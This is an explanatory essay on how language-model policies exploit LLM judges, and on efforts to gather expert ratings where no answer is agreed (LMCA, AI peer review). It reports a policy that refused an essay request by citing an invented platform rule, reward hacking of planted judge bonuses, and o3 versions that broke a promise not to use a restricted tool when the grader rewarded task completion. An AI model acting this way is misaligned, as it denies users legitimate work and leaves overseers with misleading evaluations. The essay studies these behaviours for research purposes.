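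Removing similar criteria as a block worked better than removing each one independently, improving the late average by between 0.8 and 2.8 points in the six combinations of domain and model size. If a rubric states one requirement twice and each copy has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both disappear only 25 per cent of the time when removed independently, but 50 per cent of the time when removed as a block. An existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which a policy's attempts differ did worse in medicine than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is already learning to exploit. Almost all of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

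Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, also has biases, but Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias cannot change the shape of the score curve. If the judge always marks 5 points too low, true scores of 30, 35 and 32 appear as 25, 30 and 27, and the decline still starts at the same place. They concede that this argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy changes. For example, a judge that penalizes templates unusually heavily would record a decline that most readers might not notice.

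Further evidence makes that explanation less likely. The disagreements were lopsided. At step 600, the training judge accepted 41.5 per cent of medical criteria that the reference rejected, and the reverse happened for 2.5 per cent. The late answers also had faults that a person can see without relying on either judge. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran into the length limit.

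### When the reference judge is fooled as well

If two judges make the same mistake, their scores will not diverge. This happened in experiments on reasoning judges by Liu and colleagues at Meta. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the stronger of the two training judges in the medical study. They trained small judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against the small judges.

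| Training judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | Kept rising |

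*Results from Liu and colleagues. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.*

Training against the judge with the lowest agreement in the table gave much better results than training against the one with the highest. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point.

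The outputs of the policies trained with the last two judges show that their apparent success is misleading. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The policy refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing text, then added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and the full text of the rule. The reference judge treated the rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected from this policy. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but this did not solve the problem.

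The trick also worked on another judge. On Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's creative writing with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy, a small and fairly old open model, won about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This policy added requirements the user had never set and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to hold the competing answer to those requirements too. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether a judge from another company would have done better.

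In all of these experiments, starting with Gao and colleagues', the reference was itself a model. The researchers defend this choice in different ways. Liu and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b to define the target so that they can compare training judges fairly. They point out the deception themselves, and recommend both combining several judges and training judges on the deceptive outputs that policies learn to produce.

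*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of models from three companies and requires them to be unanimous. When checked against expert verdicts, the panel's joint rejections scored about 80 on the same scale as before. However, the answers in that check came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against the study's judges. The check shows that the panel can grade ordinary answers, but a policy under training may drift far from those. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and does not rule out mistakes that the panel shares with the training judges. As outside support, it cites results on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept nearly all of its gain. But the physicians' rubrics were applied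 by GPT-4.1, which a different policy had fooled in the Meta experiments.

When judges share mistakes, an evaluation is more likely to miss over-optimisation than to report it falsely. The declines these studies report are therefore fairly convincing, especially where a reader can see the faults, but the good results are weaker evidence. The medical policy's scores rose with both gpt-oss-120b and the panel, which could mean that its answers improved on the rubric's criteria or that they contained errors all four models missed. The medical runs also ended before step 500, whereas scores in the Meta experiments rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but a short run may end before a policy finds the kind of strategy that raised the Meta scores.

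Reading the outputs revealed the invented rules because refusing to write an essay is plainly unhelpful. A misleading explanation of why the alloy weakens would be much harder to recognise.

### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deliberately putting a flaw into the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They used the score without the bonus as the reference. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of four such features on each of two datasets, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases.

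The policy discovered some features much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues explain this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For example, if 20 per cent of successful answers and 30 per cent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

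| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

*Results from Wang and colleagues for the six cases in which the policy exploited the bonus.*

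Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher. A feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common through ordinary training, and the bonus can then reinforce it. This makes exploitation harder to detect, because the features a policy exploits first are also the ones that look most like good work. Each dataset had only three cases, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

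Ordinary training raised the policy's score on HealthBench from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A policy that learned self-praise on the instruction-following dataset did not score lower on Arena-Hard, perhaps because the judge there also rewards self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to find the onset of exploitation from training logs. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not to which part of a score is the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones and placed the onset within 20 steps of the reference on average. The best general coding agent was off by 33. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

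An agent like this could work in a new domain because it needs no reference judgments there. But it has to notice a pattern in the text, and each of these runs had one deliberate and fairly conspicuous flaw. All six runs in the comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. The reference score also came from the same model as the biased score, so both shared any flaws the model already had.

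### Learning what the grader wants

The policies described so far may have learned specific habits that happened to score well. A policy could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. As long as the grader rewards good work, such a policy behaves exactly like one that aims to do good work.

To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive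 Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as the rate at which the first copy uses the feature in question, here list comprehensions, minus the rate for the second. If the first copy uses them 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

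The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership.

Another test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only with that tool. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. A developer who tested both versions only with the honesty documents would therefore have wrongly concluded that the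 late version was more honest.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three copies, one to favour the user, one the grader and one the company's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority each time. The o3 results come from versions OpenAI had not yet given safety training. The size of the trend also varied between tests.

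A model with this tendency would be especially hard to train where no good judge exists. If asked about the alloy, it would write whatever explanation it expected the judge to find convincing. Training it to behave better under one judge might only teach it more about that judge.

Varied training may encourage a general habit of predicting what the grader will reward. Suppose a run has 1,000 training steps, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind is reinforced in 100 steps, while the general habit can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds, the trick gets only ten steps, but the habit can still get 1,000. *Physics of RL* proposes this effect as a hypothesis, based on a simple mathematical model. In that model, even a habit that is very rare at the start comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

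Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it across different training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help settle whether variety in training favours reward-seeking. If it does, that would be an unwanted side effect, since developers usually add variety to help a model handle unfamiliar work.

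The evidence from real models is mixed. vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show the cause. A clearer test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, then measure the grader gap in each.

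## Collecting the first expert judgments where no answer is agreed

Researchers caught many of these failures by comparing the training judge with a better one. For a question such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, there is no better judge, so people have to make the first judgments themselves. Cooper and colleagues are doing this with LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert ratings of arguments about philosophy, decision theory, politics, AI safety and other subjects.

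### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Each item in LMCA pairs a position, which is a text arguing for something, with a critique of it. The experts rate how much the critique damages the position, and usually don't have to decide whether the position is true. Cooper and colleagues point out that few of philosophy's big debates have been settled, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important.

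The experts give seven ratings from 0 to 1. Centrality is the share of the position that would fall if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75 per cent likely because X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and either would establish Z. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because without X the chance of Z drops from 75 to 50 per cent. Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. If it makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, which is how much the critique weakens the position as a whole.

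Raters often disagree about how to divide the credit between centrality and strength. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails a vital criterion, but the criterion is actually trivial. One rater may see a successful attack on something unimportant, and another a failed attack on something important. The product of centrality and strength is low either way, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

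Several rules limit the influence of a rater's own opinions. Saying that most philosophers reject a view adds nothing to a critique's strength, and a critique that only expresses disagreement gets a low score. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly judge the critique against the plausible reading on which it does worst. They also rate a familiar objection as if they had never seen it before. But a point that anyone holding the position would obviously know already, such as that policies can have downsides, gets little or no credit.

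### An argument from "is" to "ought"

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A strong critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It is a weaker critique to say that the first premise already contains an "ought", since that premise only reports a moral belief, which anyone can do without endorsing it.

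The two critiques begin with almost the same words, so a judge has to follow the argument to tell them apart. Three experts gave the weak one overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the strong one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the weak critique 0.9.

| Rating | What it measures | Weak critique, Cooper | Weak critique, Opus 4 | Strong critique, Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
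| Centrality | How much of the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
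| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

*Ratings of two critiques of the same position. Cooper is the dataset's main rater.*

Even on an easy item like this, the experts didn't follow the rubric exactly. A correctness score of 0 is supposed to mean that every statement is wrong, but the weak critique rightly says that the argument is logically valid. One expert gave it 0.2 and the other two gave it 0. Cooper and colleagues say that large disagreements about correctness often came from rough estimates of this kind and were usually easy to resolve.

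To score a judge, Cooper and colleagues compare every pair of critiques of the same position. The penalty is zero if the judge orders the pair as the expert did, the difference between the expert's two ratings if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it ties them. The weighted pairwise ranking error is the total penalty for each position divided by the number of pairs, then averaged over positions.

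Suppose an expert rates three critiques 1.0, 0.35 and 0. A judge that swaps the top two loses 0.65 on one of the three pairs, so its error is 0.65 / 3, or about 0.22. Swapping the bottom two gives an error of only 0.12. A judge that gives all three the same rating has an error of 0.33.

Even poor ratings can have a small average error on this scale. Many positions have only weak critiques with similar ratings, and mistakes about those add little to the average. In the 2025 paper, random ratings had an average error of 0.173. GPT-5 did best, with 0.080, while two small models did no better than random.

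The ranking error uses only the order of the overall ratings. A second measure is a weighted sum of the gaps between the judge's ratings and the expert's. The weights are 0.5 for the overall rating, 0.2 for the product of centrality and strength, 0.1 each for correctness and clarity, and 0.05 each for the other two. If the expert finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall rating count. For the weak critique, Opus 4 has an error of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.73. Its average error over the whole dataset was 0.242.

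### Collecting and checking the ratings

The first version had 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and some came from philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers had models write a large number, scored them with their best LLM judges, and picked from those the judges disagreed on. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the critiques deserved it.

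Rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 1,458 ratings would take one person 243 hours, or about six working weeks, not counting extra time for longer texts or any discussion. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

Experts give their first ratings without seeing one another's. If two ratings differ widely, the experts discuss the item, and anyone who overlooked a point can add a new rating and explain the change. The original rating stays in the dataset so researchers can measure how much the experts agreed before the discussion.

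For a closer test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On the second measure, individual experts' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's error was 0.169. This comparison is biased in the experts' favor because the average includes their own final ratings.

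Comparing pairs of raters avoids that problem. Over 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other experts were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, by about 0.05 and 0.06.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussions. One was over a critique of the claim that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. Its argument was that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending partly on how compelling they found the comparison. Another disagreement was over a critique, based on people's right to choose where they live, of a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary.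 The experts disagreed about how far the proposal already took that right into account, and their ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

### Expert agreement as a ceiling

Disagreement among experts limits how closely a judge can match their ratings. If those ratings are partly random, even a judge that knew the true quality of every critique would sometimes differ from them. In the simplest model, each rating is the true quality plus an independent random error. If two equally reliable experts' ratings correlate at 0.72, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with either expert's at √0.72, or about 0.85.

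Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the current LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. LMCA's creators estimate from the agreement between experts that an ideal judge would score about 85.

Raw agreement can make raters look more reliable than they are, so statisticians usually correct it for chance. The formula in the Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* is (a − e) / (1 − e), where a is how often two raters agree and e is how often they would agree if they chose independently. Suppose two raters each call 80 per cent of critiques weak. They would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, the corrected figure is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. The correction matters for a dataset like LMCA, where the average overall rating was only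 a little above 0.3. Correlation is less affected by chance agreement, because independent ratings have a correlation of about zero.

The correction can't remove mistakes that the experts share. If they all overrate the same kind of argument, their agreement and the estimated ceiling both go up, but a judge that rates those arguments correctly will lose points.

As of August 2026, the best models still scored well below 85 on LMCA, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start approaching the ceiling about a year later. The leading model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6 on an index with an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of that index, and the rest includes tests of logical consistency and decision theory.

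### Training a judge on a few hundred ratings

A dataset of this kind can also be used to train a judge. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the LMCA team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate critiques without first writing out its reasoning. The experts had left few comments on their ratings, so the model had little expert reasoning to imitate.

The model outputs a single digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers average the digits, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. If it gives 6 and 7 a probability of one half each, the rating is 6.5. With training on this average alone, the model could reach 4.5 by splitting its probability evenly between 0 and 9, so the researchers trained it to spread its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating. This also penalizes small misses less than large ones, which makes sense when the expert's rating is itself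 uncertain.

They trained and tested the model on five splits of the data. They report the size of only one, which had 343 critiques for training. The model's ranking error on held-out critiques fell in all five splits. Training closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and had their results averaged over three attempts.

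Most of the improvement came from spotting bad critiques. In one test split, the experts had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen scored 29 per cent of them at 0.9 or higher, and afterwards it scored none that high. For human-written critiques that were just as bad, the share fell from 10 per cent to zero.

These percentages would also fall if the judge had learned to rate everything lower. The drop in ranking error is better evidence, because lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change the order. But a judge could improve its ranking by marking down anything that reads like model output, since model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak.

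The researchers tested this by rewriting the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model and its ratings hardly changed, so it probably had not merely memorised phrases. But rewriting also barely changed the original model's ratings, even though that model overrated many bad critiques, so stable ratings are not necessarily good ones. The rewrites may also have preserved other cues, such as the number of points a critique makes. One way to test for this would be to change one step of a strong critique so that it fails, keep the rest of the wording, and see whether the rating drops. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument are already close to such a pair.

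Results on Mandarin translations were less consistent, and in two of the five splits the trained judge did worse than the original model. This may be because training stopped too early. On one split, the researchers trained for 12 passes through the data instead of three.

| Test set | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

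*Weighted pairwise ranking error on one split, from the LMCA team's experiment. Lower is better.*

The longer run trained on only 262 critiques because the researchers set some aside for validation. Halving the error with so few ratings is impressive, and suggests that the original model already had much of the necessary ability. But the result comes from one split, on material from the same dataset. The researchers haven't yet trained a policy against this judge, and they expect one would find ways to exploit it.

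### Objections to the ratings

LMCA relies heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Researchers who use LMCA can inherit this dependence. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, tests models on LMCA by comparing their ratings with a single reference rater's on 747 critiques. The LMCA team responds that the other experts mostly agree with Cooper, and did so to a fair degree before any discussion. But a judge trained on one person's ratings can learn that rater's habits as well as what makes an argument good, and both will count as accuracy in a test against the same rater. Such a judge could even score above the estimated ceiling. A fairer test would use critiques that other people had rated independently.

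Writing style can also reveal a critique's source. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that long critiques by the team are almost always strong, and suspect that a judge could do well just by noticing such patterns. Raters don't see who wrote a critique, but they can often tell when it was a model. If that makes them harsher, the labels will include their bias, and rewriting the critiques after rating won't remove it. One remedy is to rewrite some critiques before the experts see them. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses only human-written critiques, which removes the contrast between people and models, though length may still be a clue.

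The objection I­ find hardest to dismiss on the published evidence is that the experts may share a school of thought.

Six people supplied the ratings in the first paper, and several of them work together. Cooper and colleagues reply that the experts agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion. They also found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement than differences in philosophical views, but concede that other raters might have produced different results.

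A school of thought can affect the ratings through the background knowledge its raters bring. One position is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and the selected child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find that view intuitive, so the critique looks strong at first, but it looks weaker to a rater who knows the serious objections philosophers have raised to the view. The rubric doesn't specify exactly how much knowledge a rater should assume. Philosophers from another tradition could rate the 52 shared critiques without seeing the existing ratings. If they agreed with one another much more than with the LMCA experts, that would be evidence of a local standard.

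Some people also object to the purpose of the work. The LMCA team hopes that better conceptual reasoning will help AI systems contribute to safety research. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) replies that weakness in this kind of reasoning is a large part of what keeps current systems safe, because it stops existing misalignment from turning into scheming. This objection affects whether a developer should want to train on the ratings, not whether the ratings are accurate.

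### Help for experts at the limit of their competence

When experts struggle to judge an output, a developer can give them a model's critique of it or a debate between two models. This may help them notice something they had missed, but it may also make them more confident without making them more accurate.

LMCA offers a little evidence. Before the group discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings of the shared critiques and could consult the verdicts of the best LLM judges. The average difference between her ratings and the final group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Her impression was that most of the benefit came from looking again, and relatively little from the LLM verdicts. The team did not test the two separately, and her final ratings are part of the group average. Still, a developer should compare any assistant with simply asking experts to take a second look.

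Opus 4's assessment of the Aunt Dahlia argument shows how a model's help could mislead an expert. It goes through the rubric step by step, calls the weak critique devastating, and explains that the first premise smuggles in a moral claim. An expert who had already seen the mistake would ignore this, but one who was unsure might be persuaded. Experts can also give a model too much credit. Cooper and colleagues describe model-written critiques that seem to make a good point by accident, but the next few lines show that the model had not understood it. A reader who knows the good version of the argument may fill it in without noticing.

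Debate has had some success on questions with known answers. Cooper and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, and Lang, Huang and Li, who found in 2025 that debate helps weak-to-strong training. Conceptual questions have no answer key to show whether a debate moved the judge in the right direction. Persuasiveness doesn't show this either, since Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2025 that language models could out-persuade people who had a financial incentive to persuade. A debater can also make an argument too complicated for anyone to find its flaw. LMCA's clarity rating is partly a response to this problem, because it lets experts mark down a critique whose meaning they can't determine.

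To measure accuracy separately from confidence, a developer could plant known flaws in some of the arguments and ask experts how sure they are of each verdict, with and without a model's critique. Suppose experts working alone are right 60 per cent of the time and report 65 per cent confidence on average. With the critique, they are right 62 per cent of the time and report 85 per cent confidence. The critique has raised accuracy by 2 points but increased overconfidence from 5 points to 23. If the developer gives confident labels more weight in training, the resulting judge could be worse than one trained on the unaided labels. The test should include cases where the critique is wrong, because experts may tend to accept its errors even when their average accuracy is good.

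Shared help can also distort the measured agreement between experts. If ten metallurgists read the same model-written critique of an explanation for the ageing alloy, their ratings may converge because they all accepted the same claim. The estimated ceiling would rise even if none of them judged any better. Recording each expert's unaided rating first, as LMCA does before its discussions, would let the developer see how much of the agreement came from the assistant.

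## Judging novel research

Reviewers, editors and citing authors have left judgments of research for decades, so an AI judge can be compared with far more than the expert ratings in LMCA. The comparisons seem to conflict. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that a model's reviews of academic papers beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that no model's ratings of research ideas had a correlation above 0.35 with scientists' ratings.

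The judges in these studies had different tasks, though. Models are now good at commenting on a finished paper and fairly good at predicting which of two papers will get more citations, but they are much less reliable at judging whether an idea is new.

### Comments on finished papers

King and Worthington studied 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that reviews academics' drafts before they submit them to a journal. The papers range from mathematical modelling to purely qualitative research. The service pays its reviewers well, and 88 per cent of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews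 without being told which was which. Former journal editors did the same for a sample.

Both the model and the editors preferred the AI reviews, which cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check whether the model was favouring another model's writing.

However, rapidPeer tells its reviewers to focus on helping the author revise, not on whether the paper meets a journal's standard, so the study compares feedback rather than verdicts. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the feedback led to better papers.

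Other comparisons of feedback are more mixed. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. In a test from Carnegie Mellon University, scientists judged every point in each review separately, and GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6 per cent of papers. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human ones for each of 22,977 papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey respondents there preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

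### Scores for finished papers

A reviewer can list real faults and still give a paper the wrong score. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents' scores correlated at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores but at 0.49 with each other. The agents also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

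Human scores are noisy too. An experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2021, found that whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on which reviewers it gets, so 0.15 probably understates how much the agents and the reviewers agreed. Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 real submissions with both human and AI-written reviews. The human scores separated accepted from rejected papers better, at 0.822 against 0.710, where 0.5 is guessing. But the people who made those decisions saw the scores, so acceptance isn't an independent test of a paper's quality.

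The agents' reviews were also repetitive. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 per cent of papers, while even the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1 per cent. Journals and conferences ask for several reviews because different people notice different things, but a second AI review may add little to the first. King and Worthington's study can't detect this loss because it compares single reviews.

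It was also easy to raise the scores without improving the research. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source text and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper, with no new experiments or human checking. The agents' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* brought both weaknesses to a wider audience in July 2026. These weaknesses matter most where a tool's scores decide what people read. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that the company QED Science used its AI tool to name the top 1 per cent of preprints (papers posted before peer review), and that researchers were divided over the list.

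*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) reports better agreement between an AI judge and people. An automated system ran small experiments on a set of research ideas and wrote a report on each. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair of reports, with five people to a pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time.

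A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another if the experts' mistakes are largely independent. Suppose each expert picks the better report 70 per cent of the time. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A judge that was always right would agree with each expert 70 per cent of the time, so on this simple model, 68 per cent is close to a perfect judge's score. But a judge that shared the majority's bias towards polished writing could score the same. There were only ten pairs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 54 to 80 per cent, so the judge may agree with the experts no more often than they agree with each other.

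### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

An idea, unlike a paper, has no results for a judge to check. Bao and colleagues ran the largest test of judges on ideas. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted the central puzzle of each, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses, and authors rated five of the proposals for their own paper. The 6,749 scientists who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

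Three models rated ideas under the same instructions as the scientists. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the literature did best, but its correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings. The models scored almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores made little difference. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same pattern on 1,381 ideas that people had scored for novelty from 1 to 5. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 and rarely identified the best or worst ideas.

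Conventional reward models did no better. Bao and colleagues made 5,000 pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently, and tested three of the highest-ranked reward models from a public benchmark. The best picked the more novel idea 49 per cent of the time. The o4-mini judge did so 43 per cent of the time, probably because it often gave both ideas nearly the same score.

Training on the scientists' ratings helped, with a 14-billion-parameter reward model reaching 69 per cent accuracy on novelty in biology and 64 per cent in social science. So the text of the ideas did contain clues to what scientists would find novel, which the untrained judges had missed. Bao and colleagues compare these results with the 61 per cent of cases in which two conference reviewers prefer the same one of two submissions. That figure comes from different people judging finished papers, so it is only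 a rough guide to how well a judge of ideas could do.

Researchers know the subject of their own paper better than almost anyone, but they aren't neutral. When an idea resembled their own hypothesis, they rated it less novel but more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt it. Their novelty ratings therefore partly measure whether they had already thought of the idea. Showing a judge the researcher's own hypotheses usually improved its ratings, but it made the o4-mini judge's novelty ratings worse when the researcher's view of what was new conflicted with the retrieved papers.

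### Telling new ideas from familiar ones

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) studied novelty separately from other qualities. The researchers searched the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for comments on originality. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with a rating in the top tenth of its area. The criteria for less novel papers were the reverse. This produced 154 novel and 145 less novel abstracts, from which they removed any experimental results.

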